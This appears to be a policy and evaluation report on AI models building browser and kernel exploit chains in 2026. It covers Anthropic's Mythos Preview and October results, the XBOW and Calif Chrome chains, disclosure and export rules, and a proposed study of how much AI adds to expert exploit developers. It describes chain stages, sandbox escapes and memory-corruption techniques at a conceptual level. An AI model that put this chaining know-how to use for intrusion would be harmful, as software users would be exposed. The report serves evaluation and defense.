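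Carlini and colleagues published such hashes in April 2026 for two browser exploit chains and other findings. They promised to release each underlying document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. They also acknowledged the method's main weakness, that a hash proves nothing about the contents of the file, which could be empty.

If the document is short and predictable, an outsider could also hash thousands of guesses and look for a match. Testers can prevent this by putting a long random number in front of the document and publishing the hash of the two together. They reveal the number along with the document.

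Testers could also publish hashes of many results and reveal only the flattering ones. Anthropic's public ledger, which held 7,349 hashes in November, reduces this risk by keeping withdrawn entries visible. The ledger lists a flaw's severity once the maintainer has the report, and adds the project's name and the type of bug after the disclosure period. Its dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the hashes. For a chain test, the testers should hash the full results, including failed attempts, and send the hash to an outsider who can vouch for the date.

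### May a government evaluator keep a flaw secret?

Governments test AI models for safety, but their intelligence agencies also use exploits. US agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell a vendor about a flaw. Under its 2017 charter, they weigh the flaw's value for intelligence and policing against the danger to the software's users. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, published a similar process in 2018, with disclosure as the default. Neither process was designed for AI evaluations, and AISI belongs to Britain's science ministry, not to GCHQ.

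The case for secrecy is that a flaw may be the only way into a terrorist's phone or a hostile state's network. An agency that can't keep its own discoveries secret may buy exploits from brokers instead, which supports a market that also supplies buyers with worse intentions. Secrecy may also do little harm if nobody else finds the flaw. Ablon and Bogart's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a RAND study of a private collection of exploits, estimated that outsiders discover only about 5.7 percent of such a stockpile each year.

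The argument against keeping a flaw secret is that every user stays exposed, including the government's own staff, and that the secret can leak. The WannaCry worm spread using an exploit leaked from America's National Security Agency. RAND's estimate also predates today's AI models. If one model found a flaw in a few days, a rival model or the next version may well find it too. AI developers would also have less reason to share unreleased models with an evaluator that used them to stockpile exploits.

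The case for secrecy therefore seems weakest for flaws found in an AI evaluation, where rediscovery is likely and the evaluator depends on the developer's trust. The contract should require the evaluator to report every flaw to the vendor on the usual schedule and forbid it from passing flaws to intelligence agencies first. Under the American charter, agreements with outside partners can restrict what the government does with a flaw, so the contract's wording matters.

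### How export rules apply

Sending an exploit abroad, even by email, can break export law. The Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 countries coordinate controls on weapons and sensitive technology, has covered hacking tools since 2013. It covers products specially designed to create, deliver or control "intrusion software", and the technology for developing such software, but not exploit code as such. Since 2017 it has exempted technology shared to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack.

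Reporting a bug to a foreign vendor is usually allowed. Sending a foreign partner the harness that built the exploit is riskier. A general-purpose AI model probably isn't "specially designed" for intrusion, but a harness made only to write exploits might be. American rules include a licence exception for many cybersecurity exports, with limits for certain countries and foreign governments. Under the same rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague in the United States can count as an export.

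Supporters of the controls want to keep spyware tools from governments that would use them against journalists and dissidents. Critics answer that vague definitions burden honest researchers while spyware companies move to countries with weaker rules. American officials dropped a stricter 2015 draft after security companies objected. The American rules generally don't cover published material, so a tester may need a licence to send an exploit to one trusted partner but not to post it for everyone.

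China's 2021 rules forbid giving an undisclosed vulnerability to any foreign organisation except the product's maker, so a tester in China could report a Chrome bug to Google but not show it to a foreign judge. International test teams can avoid most of these problems by keeping the exploit in one country and sharing only the results.

### Does publishing help defenders more than attackers?

Project Zero's main argument for publishing is that it helps defenders more than attackers. Skilled attackers study every patch anyway and quickly work out what it fixed, but defenders seldom have time for that. A published explanation lets defenders check whether the fix is complete, decide which updates are urgent and design defences against the whole class of bug.

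The argument against disclosure is that AI has made the rest of an attacker's work easier. Project Zero assumed that anyone who could complete a chain from a single published bug could also have built one without it, but an attacker with a strong model may now be able to complete a chain they couldn't before. Even a notice without details could show such an attacker where to point the model. The security expert Bruce Schneier expressed mixed feelings about Project Zero's early notices in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (Schneier on Security, 2025). Carlini and colleagues expect AI to favour defenders in the long run but think attackers could benefit first.

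However, withholding details achieves less than it used to. Anthropic's Windows trial showed that a strong model can build exploits from patches, so a vendor that releases a fix has already given attackers most of what they need. For a single bug, how quickly users install the fix probably matters more than whether the details come out after 30 or 45 days.

A full chain needs different handling because patches reveal its bugs but not the code that joins its stages. That code can be adapted to new bugs, and defenders can do most of their work without it. Testers can publish an explanation of each bug after the usual wait, but they should share the joining code and transcripts only with the affected vendors and companies that make detection tools, under the same storage rules.

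## Complete chains and vulnerability counts reported by AI developers

Anthropic published two accounts, in April and October 2026, of exploits its models built against current software. The deepest browser attack went from a web page to the operating system's kernel, but Anthropic's staff helped the model build it. Vendors have since fixed many of the bugs, so outsiders can check that those bugs existed, but it is much harder to check that the bugs worked together in one exploit, or that a model rather than a person combined them.

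### The browser exploits of April 2026

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Carlini and colleagues reported that the model had exploited zero-days in every major browser. One exploit combined four vulnerabilities and "escaped both renderer and OS sandboxes". They withheld the browser's name and almost all the technical details because no vendor had fixed the bugs. Browser makers use slightly different terms, but the phrase most likely means the exploit escaped the process sandbox, the third end point on the ladder. XBOW's Chrome chain reached the same end point four months later.

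The four-bug exploit used a JIT heap spray. Browsers compile JavaScript as a page runs (just-in-time, or JIT, compilation), so an attacker can't easily predict where anything will be in memory. A heap spray fills memory with many copies of the attacker's data, one of which will probably be in the right place. For several browsers, Mythos Preview found the bugs it needed to read and write memory and combined them into a JIT heap spray without human help.

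Carlini and colleagues write that they then worked with Mythos Preview to make the exploits more severe. In one case, they produced a web page that could read a visitor's data from another site, such as a bank. In another, they combined the exploit with a sandbox escape and a kernel privilege escalation exploit. A victim only had to open the page for the attacker to be able to write to the kernel, which counts as kernel control, the fourth end point. No browser attack in Anthropic's October report reached that end point.

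It is unclear how much the staff did. "Worked with" could mean anything from asking the model to try for more to choosing the parts and repairing the code that joined them. Even a small contribution can matter, as Calif's four-word hint did. Elsewhere in the post, Carlini and colleagues list a heap spray leading to a browser sandbox escape among the exploits that Mythos Preview wrote autonomously. That may be the four-bug exploit, and the kernel chain may be an extension of it or separate work. The most cautious reading is that the model escaped at least one browser's sandbox by itself and that people helped it continue to the kernel.

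### Mythos Preview's kernel exploits

Mythos Preview also attacked kernels directly. Carlini and colleagues could describe one of these exploits in detail because the bug was already public. The bug was in the network file-sharing code in the kernel of FreeBSD, an operating system that mostly runs on servers, and for 17 years it had let outsiders take full control of a machine. After a single prompt, Mythos Preview scanned hundreds of files over several hours, found the bug and wrote the exploit. An outside security company provided independent evidence that the bug was exploitable when it got the older Claude Opus 4.6 to exploit it, though only with human guidance.

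One bug was enough to take control of the FreeBSD kernel because the usual defences were missing. FreeBSD doesn't randomise its kernel's address, and the compiler's check for this type of overflow didn't cover the faulty function. Gaining control of a kernel therefore doesn't always require an exploit chain.

Linux has stronger defences, and Mythos Preview did much worse when attacking it remotely. It found many kernel bugs that an attacker could trigger over the network, but it failed to exploit any of them, even after several thousand scans of the code. Starting from an ordinary user account, it built nearly a dozen exploits that each combined two to four bugs. One exploit used one bug to find the kernel's randomised address, another to read an important data structure, and a third to write to memory that the kernel had already freed.

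These Linux exploits are good evidence that the model can combine bugs. They used zero-days, so the model can't have reproduced a published exploit. But each crossed only one boundary, from an ordinary account to the kernel. To use one after a browser exploit, an attacker would have to make it work from inside a sandboxed renderer or escape the sandbox first.

### The five exploits of October 2026

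On 27 October, Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) described five "attack chains" by an "unreleased, internal research model". Only the attack on Chrome is a full browser chain by Google's definition, and none of the five chains reaches the kernel from a web page.

| Target | Where the attack starts | What the attacker gains | Place on the ladder |
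|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome on macOS | Web page | The ability to run programs with the user's rights | Code outside the process sandbox |
| Safari | Web page | Data from other sites, browsing history and cookies | Closest to control inside the engine sandbox |
| Android | USB cable plugged into a locked phone | Photos and other personal data | None |
| Windows | Network traffic to a server that answers HTTP/3 requests | Repeated crashes | None |
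| Linux | Network traffic to a server that listens for Multipath TCP connections | Commands with full administrator rights | Kernel control, but not from a browser |

The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows* (2026) describes the four bugs in the Chrome chain. The first corrupted memory in V8. The second escaped the engine sandbox and gave the attacker control of the renderer. The third, a race condition in CacheStorage, which lets websites store files in the browser, leaked information about the browser process's memory layout. The fourth, a use-after-free bug in Chrome's sign-in feature FedCM, let the exploit run code outside the process sandbox. MiraclePtr is meant to stop this type of bug, so it presumably didn't protect the memory involved.

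Like two of the bugs in Calif's chain, the CacheStorage bug crossed no boundary but supplied addresses that a later stage needed.

The demonstration ran in Chrome with standard settings on a Mac, and opened the Calculator app within seconds of the page loading. The chain reaches no further into the system than the four-bug exploit from April, and less far than the one that staff helped extend to the kernel. But Anthropic named the browser and the faulty components this time, so outsiders can check much more of its account.

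**Safari.** The attack began with a memory bug in Safari's JavaScript engine. Mynavi News' *Anthropicの未公開AI、複数の脆弱性を組み合わせた攻撃コードを開発* (2026) reports that the exploit gained full access to a region of the browser's memory and changed a value there to turn off the same-origin policy, which stops one website from reading another's data. A malicious page could then read a visitor's email or bank account if the visitor was signed in. TecnoAndroid's *Claude concatena exploit reali* adds that a flaw in the renderer's message channel exposed the browsing history and cookies.

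IlSoftware.it's *Anthropic Claude trova e concatena exploit reali contro Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows* notes that the exploit never had to run native code. It therefore ranks near the bottom of the ladder, despite the harm it could do. Mythos Preview had produced the same kind of cross-site data theft in April with help from Anthropic's staff.

**Android.** An attacker with a stolen, locked phone could copy its photos over USB without the unlock code. The model combined weaknesses in Android's public code and in the closed-source Google Play services, and tested the attack on a physical Pixel 9. According to TecnoAndroid, the flaws let the attacker bypass the block on USB transfers from a locked phone and continue pairing as if someone had confirmed the code. The exploit joined several flaws, but it doesn't fit on the ladder, which assumes an attack through a web page or a message.

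A few network packets could crash a Windows server, and an attacker could keep it down by sending more. The faulty code ran in the kernel and read past the end of a block of memory, but the attack could not run code or steal data, according to Mynavi News. IT之家's *Claude AI 找漏洞实战* reports a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. The accounts describe only one vulnerability, so "chain" is a loose term for it.

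How the model found the Windows bug is more impressive than the attack. TecnoAndroid reports that Anthropic gave the model compiled files and reverse-engineering tools such as Ghidra, but no source code. The model had to reconstruct the component in C and check its conclusions against the original files. Extending a browser chain to the Windows kernel would require the same skill.

Multipath TCP lets one internet connection use several network routes at once. The Linux kernel had a race condition that an attacker could exploit on servers that listened for these connections, without a login or any action by a user. Clubic's *Claude a réussi à pirater Chrome, Safari et Android* explains that the exploit used this flaw twice, first to learn how memory was arranged and then to take control of the kernel's execution.

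According to IT之家, the demonstration took 53 minutes, including 48 minutes to leak a kernel address. This seems to be the time the finished exploit took to run, not the time the model took to write it. An attacker can usually spend an hour attacking a server, but someone targeted through a browser may close the page after a few seconds, and Pwn2Own allows browser entries only ten minutes per attempt.

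The Linux exploit may be the biggest advance in the October report because Mythos Preview had failed at the same kind of attack in April. But the two results aren't a fair comparison of the models, since the bugs were different and Anthropic may have spent far more on the later search.

The five results weren't all new in October. Microsoft fixed the Windows bug in April and Apple released its Safari fix on 29 June, while the Linux fix came on 15 October and the Chrome fix on 20 October. The date of the report is therefore not a reliable guide to when a model first became able to do these things.

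### What outsiders can confirm

In its notes for Chrome 156, Google credits "Xinyang Ge of Anthropic, assisted by Claude" with finding some bugs. Apple likewise credits Anthropic's researchers and Claude in its notes for iOS 26.5.2. Neither company benefits from exaggerating its own security problems, so these credits are strong evidence that the bugs were real and that Anthropic found them.

Google's notes cover only part of the October report, however. The Hacker News found that they don't credit Anthropic for all 62 Chrome vulnerabilities it says it reported. IlSoftware.it lists examples from the notes in components such as Chrome's PDF viewer and accessibility features, but none in CacheStorage or FedCM. That list is incomplete, so it isn't evidence against Anthropic's account, but a reader would have to match each of the four bugs in the chain to a fix separately.

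The public record of the Windows vulnerability does not list who found it. The record places the bug in HTTP.sys, the Windows component that handles web requests, whereas Anthropic described a bug in the kernel's handling of QUIC, a network protocol. The two descriptions may refer to the same flaw, because HTTP/3 runs over QUIC.

The Android attack has the weakest outside confirmation. The Hacker News found no public record of Google's fix, but that isn't good evidence that the flaws remain. Part of the attack went through Google Play services, which Google updates separately from Android, so a fix might not appear in Android's security bulletins.

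Even a complete set of credits wouldn't prove that the Chrome chain worked, because vendors would fix these four bugs whether or not anyone had joined them. To confirm the chain, someone outside Anthropic would have to run the exploit on a vulnerable copy of Chrome, as Google did with XBOW's exploit before paying for it. Root.cz's *Nepublikovaný model Anthropicu sestavil exploity pro Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows i Linux* notes that only Anthropic published the results and that Anthropic's report documents no independent replication.

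Outsiders could check the exploit without access to the unreleased model, but to check what the model did they would need that access, or at least the full transcripts. Anthropic says the work needed only "initial prompting" and "little human involvement", but The Hacker News points out that Anthropic doesn't break down what people did at each step. Clubic describes months of work on a platform that ran many agents in parallel, some inspecting code and others looking for ways round a program's restrictions. Even if nobody helped once a run had started, the people who designed that platform and chose the targets may have contributed a lot.

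Mynavi News reports that Anthropic ended with a much broader claim, that anyone can now develop such exploits without human intervention. The five cases don't establish that, because Anthropic's own specialists ran them using a model that outsiders can't use.

Security researchers Bruce Schneier and David Lie had raised similar objections to the April results in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security. They called the results a "highlight reel" and asked how often the model had reported bugs that didn't exist. Skilled people would still have to sort through the output of a model that raised thousands of false alarms. Schneier and Lie called for independent audits and for developers to publish overall performance figures.

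The Anthropic team partly answered the question about false alarms. For memory-corruption bugs, automated tools can confirm whether the program misuses memory, and Mozilla confirmed all 112 Firefox bugs that Opus 4.6 found and Anthropic reported. Contractors also reviewed 198 of Mythos Preview's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating for 89 percent of them. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that many of their claims were hard to verify, which is why they published hashes of their evidence.

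False alarms matter less for a chain, because an exploit either opens the calculator or doesn't, but selective reporting matters more. If a developer publishes five successes, readers need to know how many similar projects failed and what they cost. The April post gives a few such figures for bug-finding. A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The run that found the best-known bug, a 27-year-old flaw that lets attackers crash the machine, cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it.

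Two outside companies have tested parts of the April claims. Schneier and Lie report that the security company Aisle reproduced many of the published examples with smaller, cheaper public models. This weakens the claim that Mythos Preview was uniquely good at finding bugs, but it can't settle the question about browser chains because Anthropic withheld the details Aisle would have needed.

The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare reached a more favourable conclusion after testing Mythos Preview on more than 50 of its own and open-source code repositories. Tarre (2026) reports in *Anthropic model can chain bugs into exploits, Cloudflare* that the model combined minor flaws into more serious attacks and wrote code to prove that they worked. Other leading models often found some of the same bugs but didn't turn them into working exploits. Cloudflare had early access through Anthropic's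 Project Glasswing, so it wasn't fully independent, and it didn't test browser sandboxes. Its results support the general claim that Mythos Preview is good at combining flaws, but they don't confirm any of the browser or kernel chains.

### What OpenAI and Google have reported

OpenAI's reports of browser chains by GPT-6 Astra have the same limitation as Anthropic's, because the company that made the model is the main source for what it did.

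OpenAI's bug reports are easier to check. Kumari reports in *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari* that the company's researchers found five exploitable flaws in V8 and more than ten in WebKit, the browser engine behind Safari. They found these through Patch the Planet, a project in which OpenAI uses Codex to find and confirm flaws in browsers and operating systems. Such flaws would normally be only the first part of a chain.

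GPT-5.5 also found a flaw in Firefox's handling of WebAssembly during OpenAI's safety tests. Mozilla fixed it two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, and OpenAI noted that nobody demonstrated a Firefox exploit there. The fix may explain why teams withdrew one or both of the Firefox entries, though their reasons aren't public.

Google's July 2026 account of its AI work on Chrome describes individual bugs rather than complete exploit chains. Early that year, the Chrome security team built agents that used Gemini to look for vulnerabilities. One bug they found was a 13-year-old sandbox escape that let a compromised renderer trick the browser process into reading local files. An attacker could have used it after a V8 exploit to steal documents without running any code outside the sandbox.

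Google says its bug-finding models analyse source code "strictly at rest", on machines without general internet access. A separate system tries to reproduce any bug report that comes with a demonstration. These tools can show that a bug is real, but Google doesn't report using them to build complete exploits. The fact that Google hasn't reported a Chrome chain therefore isn't evidence that Gemini couldn't build one.

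### What vulnerability counts add

A count of bugs is most useful when the developer breaks it down by attack stage. Anthropic reported 62 Chrome vulnerabilities, all of which it or Google rated high or critical. According to Kumari, 21 could help an attacker take over the renderer and 13 were sandbox escapes. If all 62 had been renderer bugs, the threat would have been much smaller, because none of them would get an attacker out of the browser.

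Having several bugs for each stage makes a chain more likely because the attacker can afford failures. Suppose a model can turn any given renderer bug into a working stage 20 percent of the time, and any given sandbox escape 10 percent of the time. With one bug of each type, it gets both stages only 2 percent of the time. With 21 renderer bugs and 13 escapes, and assuming that each success is independent, the chance of getting both is

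(1 − 0.8²¹) × (1 − 0.9¹³) ≈ 0.99 × 0.75 ≈ 0.74

The percentages are invented, but large numbers of bugs would have a similar effect with other values. The result is the chance of having a working exploit for each stage, which doesn't guarantee a complete chain. If every sandbox escape needs an address from the browser process and the model has no bug that leaks one, it can't finish the chain however many escapes it has. In Anthropic's chain, the CacheStorage bug leaked that address.

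The count may also overstate how many bugs an attacker could have combined. Google had fixed all 62 by Chrome 156, but probably over several releases, and some may not have existed in the same version as others. The term "sandbox escape" can cover bugs with very different effects. The 13-year-old bug that Google found let an attacker read files, while the FedCM bug let Anthropic's exploit run code.

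Opus 4.6 was much better at finding bugs in Firefox than at exploiting them. It found 112 real bugs, but when Anthropic had it try several hundred times to exploit the ones it had submitted, only two attempts worked. Mozilla later used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities for Firefox 150, released in April 2026. That is a large number for one release, and Mozilla's decision to fix them is better evidence that they were real than an AI developer's own estimate would be. It still doesn't show how many of the 271 an attacker could have exploited, or whether they included every vulnerability a full chain would need.

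Anthropic's tests on about a thousand open-source projects measured the gap between crashes and exploits more directly. The researchers ran each model once on roughly 7,000 entry points (places where a program takes in outside data) and graded the worst crash on a five-level scale. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at the two lowest levels but took full control of a program's execution only ten times. Opus 4.6 caused somewhat under half as many low-level crashes and never took full control. As in Anthropic's Windows trial, the models differed far more in exploits than in crashes.

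The totals are even less informative when they don't separate AI discoveries from others. Google's figure of 1,072 security bugs fixed in Chrome 149 and 150 includes bugs found by outside researchers and older automated testing tools, and Google gives no separate number for AI. The company credits AI with generating candidate fixes for most vulnerabilities, so the increase probably reflects faster repairs as well as more discoveries. In May, its AI tools also blocked more than 20 vulnerabilities in new code before they reached users. The number of bugs available to attackers depends on how many remain in the version people use, which can fall even as discoveries rise.

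The Discord project shows that a chain can remain unfinished even when suitable bugs are available. Hacktron's researcher never used the public process-sandbox escapes he had listed, because he ran out of patience guiding Claude Opus. He still estimated about a 60 percent chance of taking over Claude Desktop with a few thousand dollars and enough supervision.

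## Measuring what the AI adds to expert exploit developers

Hacktron's researcher thought a few thousand dollars and enough supervision would probably have finished the job. Experts supervised most of the chains reported in 2026, which makes it hard to tell how much the AI contributed. The relevant measure is uplift, the difference access to an AI system makes to what a person or team achieves. A model that can't build a chain alone may still provide a lot of uplift if it lets three experts do the work of thirty.

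One prediction is that professionals working with AI would build full chains before models did so alone, because a chain fails if any part is missing and an expert can supply the part the model lacks. Penligent, citing OpenAI's safety report, says GPT-5.6 still had difficulty with judgement in exploit development, turning crashes into controlled primitives, and discarding bugs that could only crash a program or trip an internal check. Experienced exploit writers are good at all three. A commenter on Calif's blog who uses AI in exploit work said that talk of AI consistently producing full iPhone and Chrome chains without human researchers felt like "snake oil".

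### Which came first

For any single model, the prediction is almost true by definition. An expert can always let the model work alone, so the two together should do at least as well as the model. How long the model still needs the expert matters more, and that changed quickly in 2026. Early in the year, Anthropic wrote that Claude wasn't yet writing full-chain exploits, and that its latest browser exploit worked only in a test environment that lacked some of a modern browser's defences. By April, the company was reporting full-chain exploits.

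| Date | Exploit | Furthest point reached | Role of people | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview, four-bug browser exploit | Code outside the process sandbox | Apparently none after the first prompt | Anthropic |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview, browser exploit extended to the kernel | Kernel control | Anthropic's staff worked with the model | Anthropic |
| June 2026 | Calif's Chrome chain | GPU process | Three part-time researchers directed the work | Calif, which published part of the code |
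| August 2026 | XBOW's Chrome chain | Code outside the process sandbox | Researchers directed the work | Google, which paid for the exploit |
| October 2026 | Anthropic's research model, Chrome chain | Code outside the process sandbox | "Little human involvement" | Anthropic |

The prediction was wrong if Anthropic's account of April is right, because a model would have escaped a browser's process sandbox on its own four months before XBOW's team did it with AI. But the prediction has held so far if only independently checked exploits count. XBOW's exploit is the only one on the list that an outside organisation has confirmed as a whole, and people directed it.

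The order also depends on who had access to which model. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview before almost anyone else, while Calif and XBOW worked with other tools. Companies that sell exploits to governments don't announce their work, so one of them may have built a chain with AI first.

GPT-5.6 Sol allows a better comparison because people have tried it both with and without expert help. In one of OpenAI's evaluations, GPT-5.6 produced no working full chain by itself against real targets, but XBOW's researchers used Sol to build one. The budgets and targets probably differed, so the researchers may not account for all of the difference. Even so, testing the model alone would have given a poor idea of what a skilled team could do with it.

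### XBOW's six-day chain

XBOW's team built its chain from Sunday 2 August to Friday 7 August 2026, using three previously unreported bugs. The first was in Maglev, one of V8's compilers, and let the exploit read and write memory inside the engine sandbox. The second was in Chrome's handling of animated images. The engine sandbox worked as designed, but other code in the renderer trusted data that an attacker inside the sandbox could change. This let the exploit write outside that sandbox and then run native code in the renderer. The third was in Crashpad, the component that records crashes, which runs without a process sandbox. With all three bugs, a web page could open the Windows calculator.

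Google paid its $250,000 full-chain reward for the exploit. IlSoftware.it's *Chrome violato in 6 giorni con l'AI* reports that the fixes reached users in August and September, before XBOW published its account on 13 October.

According to Dolan-Gavitt, the researchers divided the work into five parallel campaigns instead of asking one agent to build the whole exploit: a broad search for vulnerabilities, memory corruption in V8, an escape from the engine sandbox, an escape from the process sandbox, and integration. Agents running Sol searched source code, tested hypotheses, wrote programs to demonstrate the bugs and developed the exploit's stages. The researchers chose targets, supplied context, challenged results, redirected searches and decided which components to join. They also had backup routes, so one unusable bug wouldn't stop the project.

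Playtech's *Un AI a ajutat cercetătorii să „spargă” Chrome în șase zile*, which relays an article in The Register, reports that Dolan-Gavitt stressed that a good deal of human expertise and judgement went into the chain. XBOW sells AI security testing, so he had a commercial reason to credit the AI, which makes this admission more convincing than praise for the agents would be.

XBOW's own estimate, given by Dolan-Gavitt, is that a team of four would have needed six to nine months for such a chain before large language models. That implies the work went roughly 30 to 45 times faster in calendar time, but the saving in labour depends on how many researchers took part. If ten had worked all six days, they would have spent 60 working days, compared with roughly 500 to 750 in the estimate, a saving of about eight- to thirteenfold. The $40,000 in model charges, which XBOW reconstructed from its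 logs, would come on top of their wages.

XBOW's first submission to Google took two months, about ten times as long as the team's later chain. But the team had presumably learned a lot from its first submission, and models improved during the year, so the comparison can't separate these effects.

### Calif's part-time chain

Three people at Calif worked on their exploit chain part-time for about three months, using Gemini, Claude and Codex. They found a bug in Chrome's GPU process at the start of March 2026 and the V8 bugs about a month later. Two weeks after that, they had working exploits for the renderer. They demonstrated the chain on Windows in early May and made it reliable by the first week of June. The chain used five bugs, and the team collected $117,000 from Google's reward programme.

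Calif believes the decisive factor in finding the bugs was choosing what information to give the AI. The researchers asked for a shortlist of exploitable bugs, then discussed each candidate with the AI until they had confirmed or rejected it, rather than sending agents to search by themselves.

Claude also supplied an idea that the researchers lacked. They could read the GPU process's memory only as coordinates drawn as pixels, and they didn't know how to recover the exact bytes. Claude suggested Sterbenz's lemma, a result about when a computer can subtract one number from another without rounding error. Counting only the hints that the researchers gave Claude would miss this contribution.

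| Work | XBOW | Calif |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding where to look | Researchers picked the targets | Researchers chose what information the AI received |
| Finding bugs | Agents searched the source code | AI suggested candidates, and researchers confirmed or rejected them |
| Building the stages | Agents developed them and researchers redirected failing searches | AI did most of the work, including arranging the browser's memory |
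| Checking the results | Researchers challenged what the agents reported | Researchers tested the reliability that the AI claimed |
| Joining the stages | Researchers chose the components | Claude moved the exploit to Chrome after a hint |

In both projects, people mainly made choices and checked results while the AI did most of the detailed work. Calif's researchers think AI is best at tasks that a patient person could do by hand, such as tracing a variable through a few functions or repeatedly adjusting an exploit's memory layout. If they're right, the AI mostly helped them work faster rather than do things they couldn't do before, with Sterbenz's lemma as an exception.

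### Why these cases don't measure uplift

Both projects show assisted capability, meaning that people with AI could build such an exploit. They don't measure uplift, because no matched team tried the same task without AI.

Calif, like XBOW, made its own comparison, writing that the same effort had taken top offensive security firms six months to a year, with people working full-time. The two companies' estimates are similar, but that may only mean that both share the industry's usual assumptions. Exploit firms seldom publish how long their work takes. Chrome has also changed, so building a chain in 2026 is not the same task as building one in 2022.

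Luck also affects how long a project takes, since a team that happens to find a suitable set of bugs in the first week will finish early with or without AI. Teams that used AI and failed have little reason to write about it, so published cases probably make AI look more useful than it usually is. The people who volunteer for such projects also tend to be good at working with AI, so their results may not carry over to other experts.

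Ziegler (2026) writes in *We Ran 1,060 Autonomous Attacks. Here's What the Industry Gets Wrong* that XBOW's agents took 28 minutes to match an assessment that took a senior penetration tester 40 hours. This compares AI alone with one person alone, on work much easier than a browser chain, so it doesn't measure how much AI adds to an expert's work. An agent this much faster than a person could still add little on harder targets if the expert had to check everything it produced.

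### A study that would measure it

To measure uplift, testers need to randomly assign experts to work on the same targets with or without AI. Otherwise the most enthusiastic AI users would choose the AI group, and testers could not separate the effect of their skill from the effect of the model. Testers should also run the model alone on the same targets, which takes almost none of the experts' time and shows whether the experts add anything.

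The targets should be n-days that an expert has already chained, in software frozen at one version. Everyone should receive the same bugs and background material, because otherwise the results would partly measure who found a good bug first. Testers have to exclude anyone who has worked on these bugs before. Building a complete chain from scratch would take too long for a group without AI, if XBOW's estimate is roughly right. With the bugs supplied, an expert might build a chain of moderately easy stages in about four weeks. That figure is a guess, and a pilot with two or three people should check it first.

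The testers should record the furthest end point each person reaches on the ladder and the working hours taken to reach each end point along the way. Both groups might fail to escape the process sandbox, but the group with the AI might get native code running in the renderer in three days while the group without it takes three weeks. That would be substantial uplift, but a test that recorded only finished chains would show none. An automated grader can check the end points without knowing which group an exploit came from.

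A study should specify the AI group's model access as exactly as it specifies the target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0 percent of a set of advanced security requests, while standard GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent. A special access tier raised Sol's figure to 2.0 percent. These percentages reflect refusals as well as skill, so two studies with different access could reach opposite conclusions about nearly the same model. A model that scores low on one set of requests can still be useful for this work, since XBOW built its chain with Sol. Participants also need practice with the harness, or the study will measure how fast they learn it.

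It may be harder to keep the control group from using AI. Many experts now use it every day, and without it they may work worse than they did before they adopted it. Testers should let this group choose its usual debuggers and scripts, supply documentation offline, and record participants' screens. The control group will still have lost a familiar tool, which may slightly exaggerate the uplift. Recruiting people who have never used AI would avoid that problem, but they probably differ from the AI group in other ways.

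### Logging what the expert did

Each time a person intervenes in the AI group, the log should include their exact words, the time, what the model was doing and why they stepped in. Reviewers who don't know the outcome can then sort the interventions into administrative steps, choices between the model's proposals, corrections of errors, and new ideas.

Hacktron's researcher describes his 20 hours of help as "purely operational", and he never used the debugger or taught Claude any exploitation techniques. A better harness might have stopped the hopeless sessions for him, but it couldn't have supplied Calif's four-word hint.

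Testers can measure the value of an expert's hint by saving the model's context and the state of its machine just before the hint, then replaying from that point ten times with a neutral instruction such as "continue". If the model gets past the obstacle in seven replays, the expert mainly saved time. If it never does, the hint probably supplied something the model lacked, although ten failures are still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26 percent. Replays need no further work from the expert, so testers can run many of them. They can also repeat them with a newer model to find out whether it still needs the hint.

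### How many experts are enough

Few people can exploit browsers at this level. Pwn2Own Berlin attracted six browser entries in 2026. A study would have to compete with employers and bounties for these experts' time, so recruiting 20 of them would be a good result.

With ten experts in each group, a trial could detect only a huge effect on the success rate. If nobody succeeded without AI, at least five of the ten with AI would have to succeed for the difference to be significant at the usual 5 percent level. A true rise from 10 to 80 percent would reach significance 84 percent of the time, but a rise from 20 to 50 percent, which would matter a great deal in practice, would do so only 13 percent of the time. Detecting that smaller rise reliably takes about 45 experts in each group.

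A crossover design makes better use of a small pool of experts. Each expert attacks one target with AI and another of similar difficulty without it, with the order and the pairing randomized. Differences in skill matter much less because each expert's results with AI are compared with their own results without it. If the AI's effect on working time typically differs from person to person by a factor of three in either direction, twenty experts would be enough for an 80 percent chance of detecting an average halving of the time.

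That calculation assumes that nearly everyone finishes both tasks, so the tasks have to be manageable without AI. The main outcome should therefore be hours taken when testing single stages, and the furthest end point reached when testing whole chains. Experts may also learn techniques from the AI in the first period and use them in the second, which would hide part of the uplift. If the people who had AI first do unusually well afterwards, the testers should use only the first period's results, even though this makes the sample smaller.

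The cost is high but not prohibitive. At an assumed $1,500 a day, 20 experts working two four-week periods would cost $1.2 million, plus model charges. Shorter tasks would produce more results for the money. But results from the same person are not independent, so testers who treated 200 results from 20 people as 200 independent results would be far too confident in their findings.

### What attackers have done with AI

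Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 11 May, describes the first zero-day exploit that Google believes attackers developed with AI. Criminals had a Python script that bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular open-source, web-based system administration tool, and they planned to use it against many targets at once. Google reported the flaw to the vendor and thinks its discovery may have prevented the attack.

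The flaw was real, but Google inferred the AI's role from the exploit script, which contained many explanatory comments, a made-up severity score and tidy, textbook-style formatting. Google has high confidence that a model helped the criminals both find and exploit the flaw. It doesn't think they used Gemini, so its own records probably couldn't confirm the inference. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) calls the incident the first confirmed case, which is stronger than Google's wording.

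This exploit was far from a full chain. The attacker needed a valid username and password, the bug was a mistaken assumption about whom to trust, and the exploit involved no memory corruption or sandbox escape. Google thinks language models are especially good at noticing this kind of error because they can compare what the code does with what its developer evidently intended.

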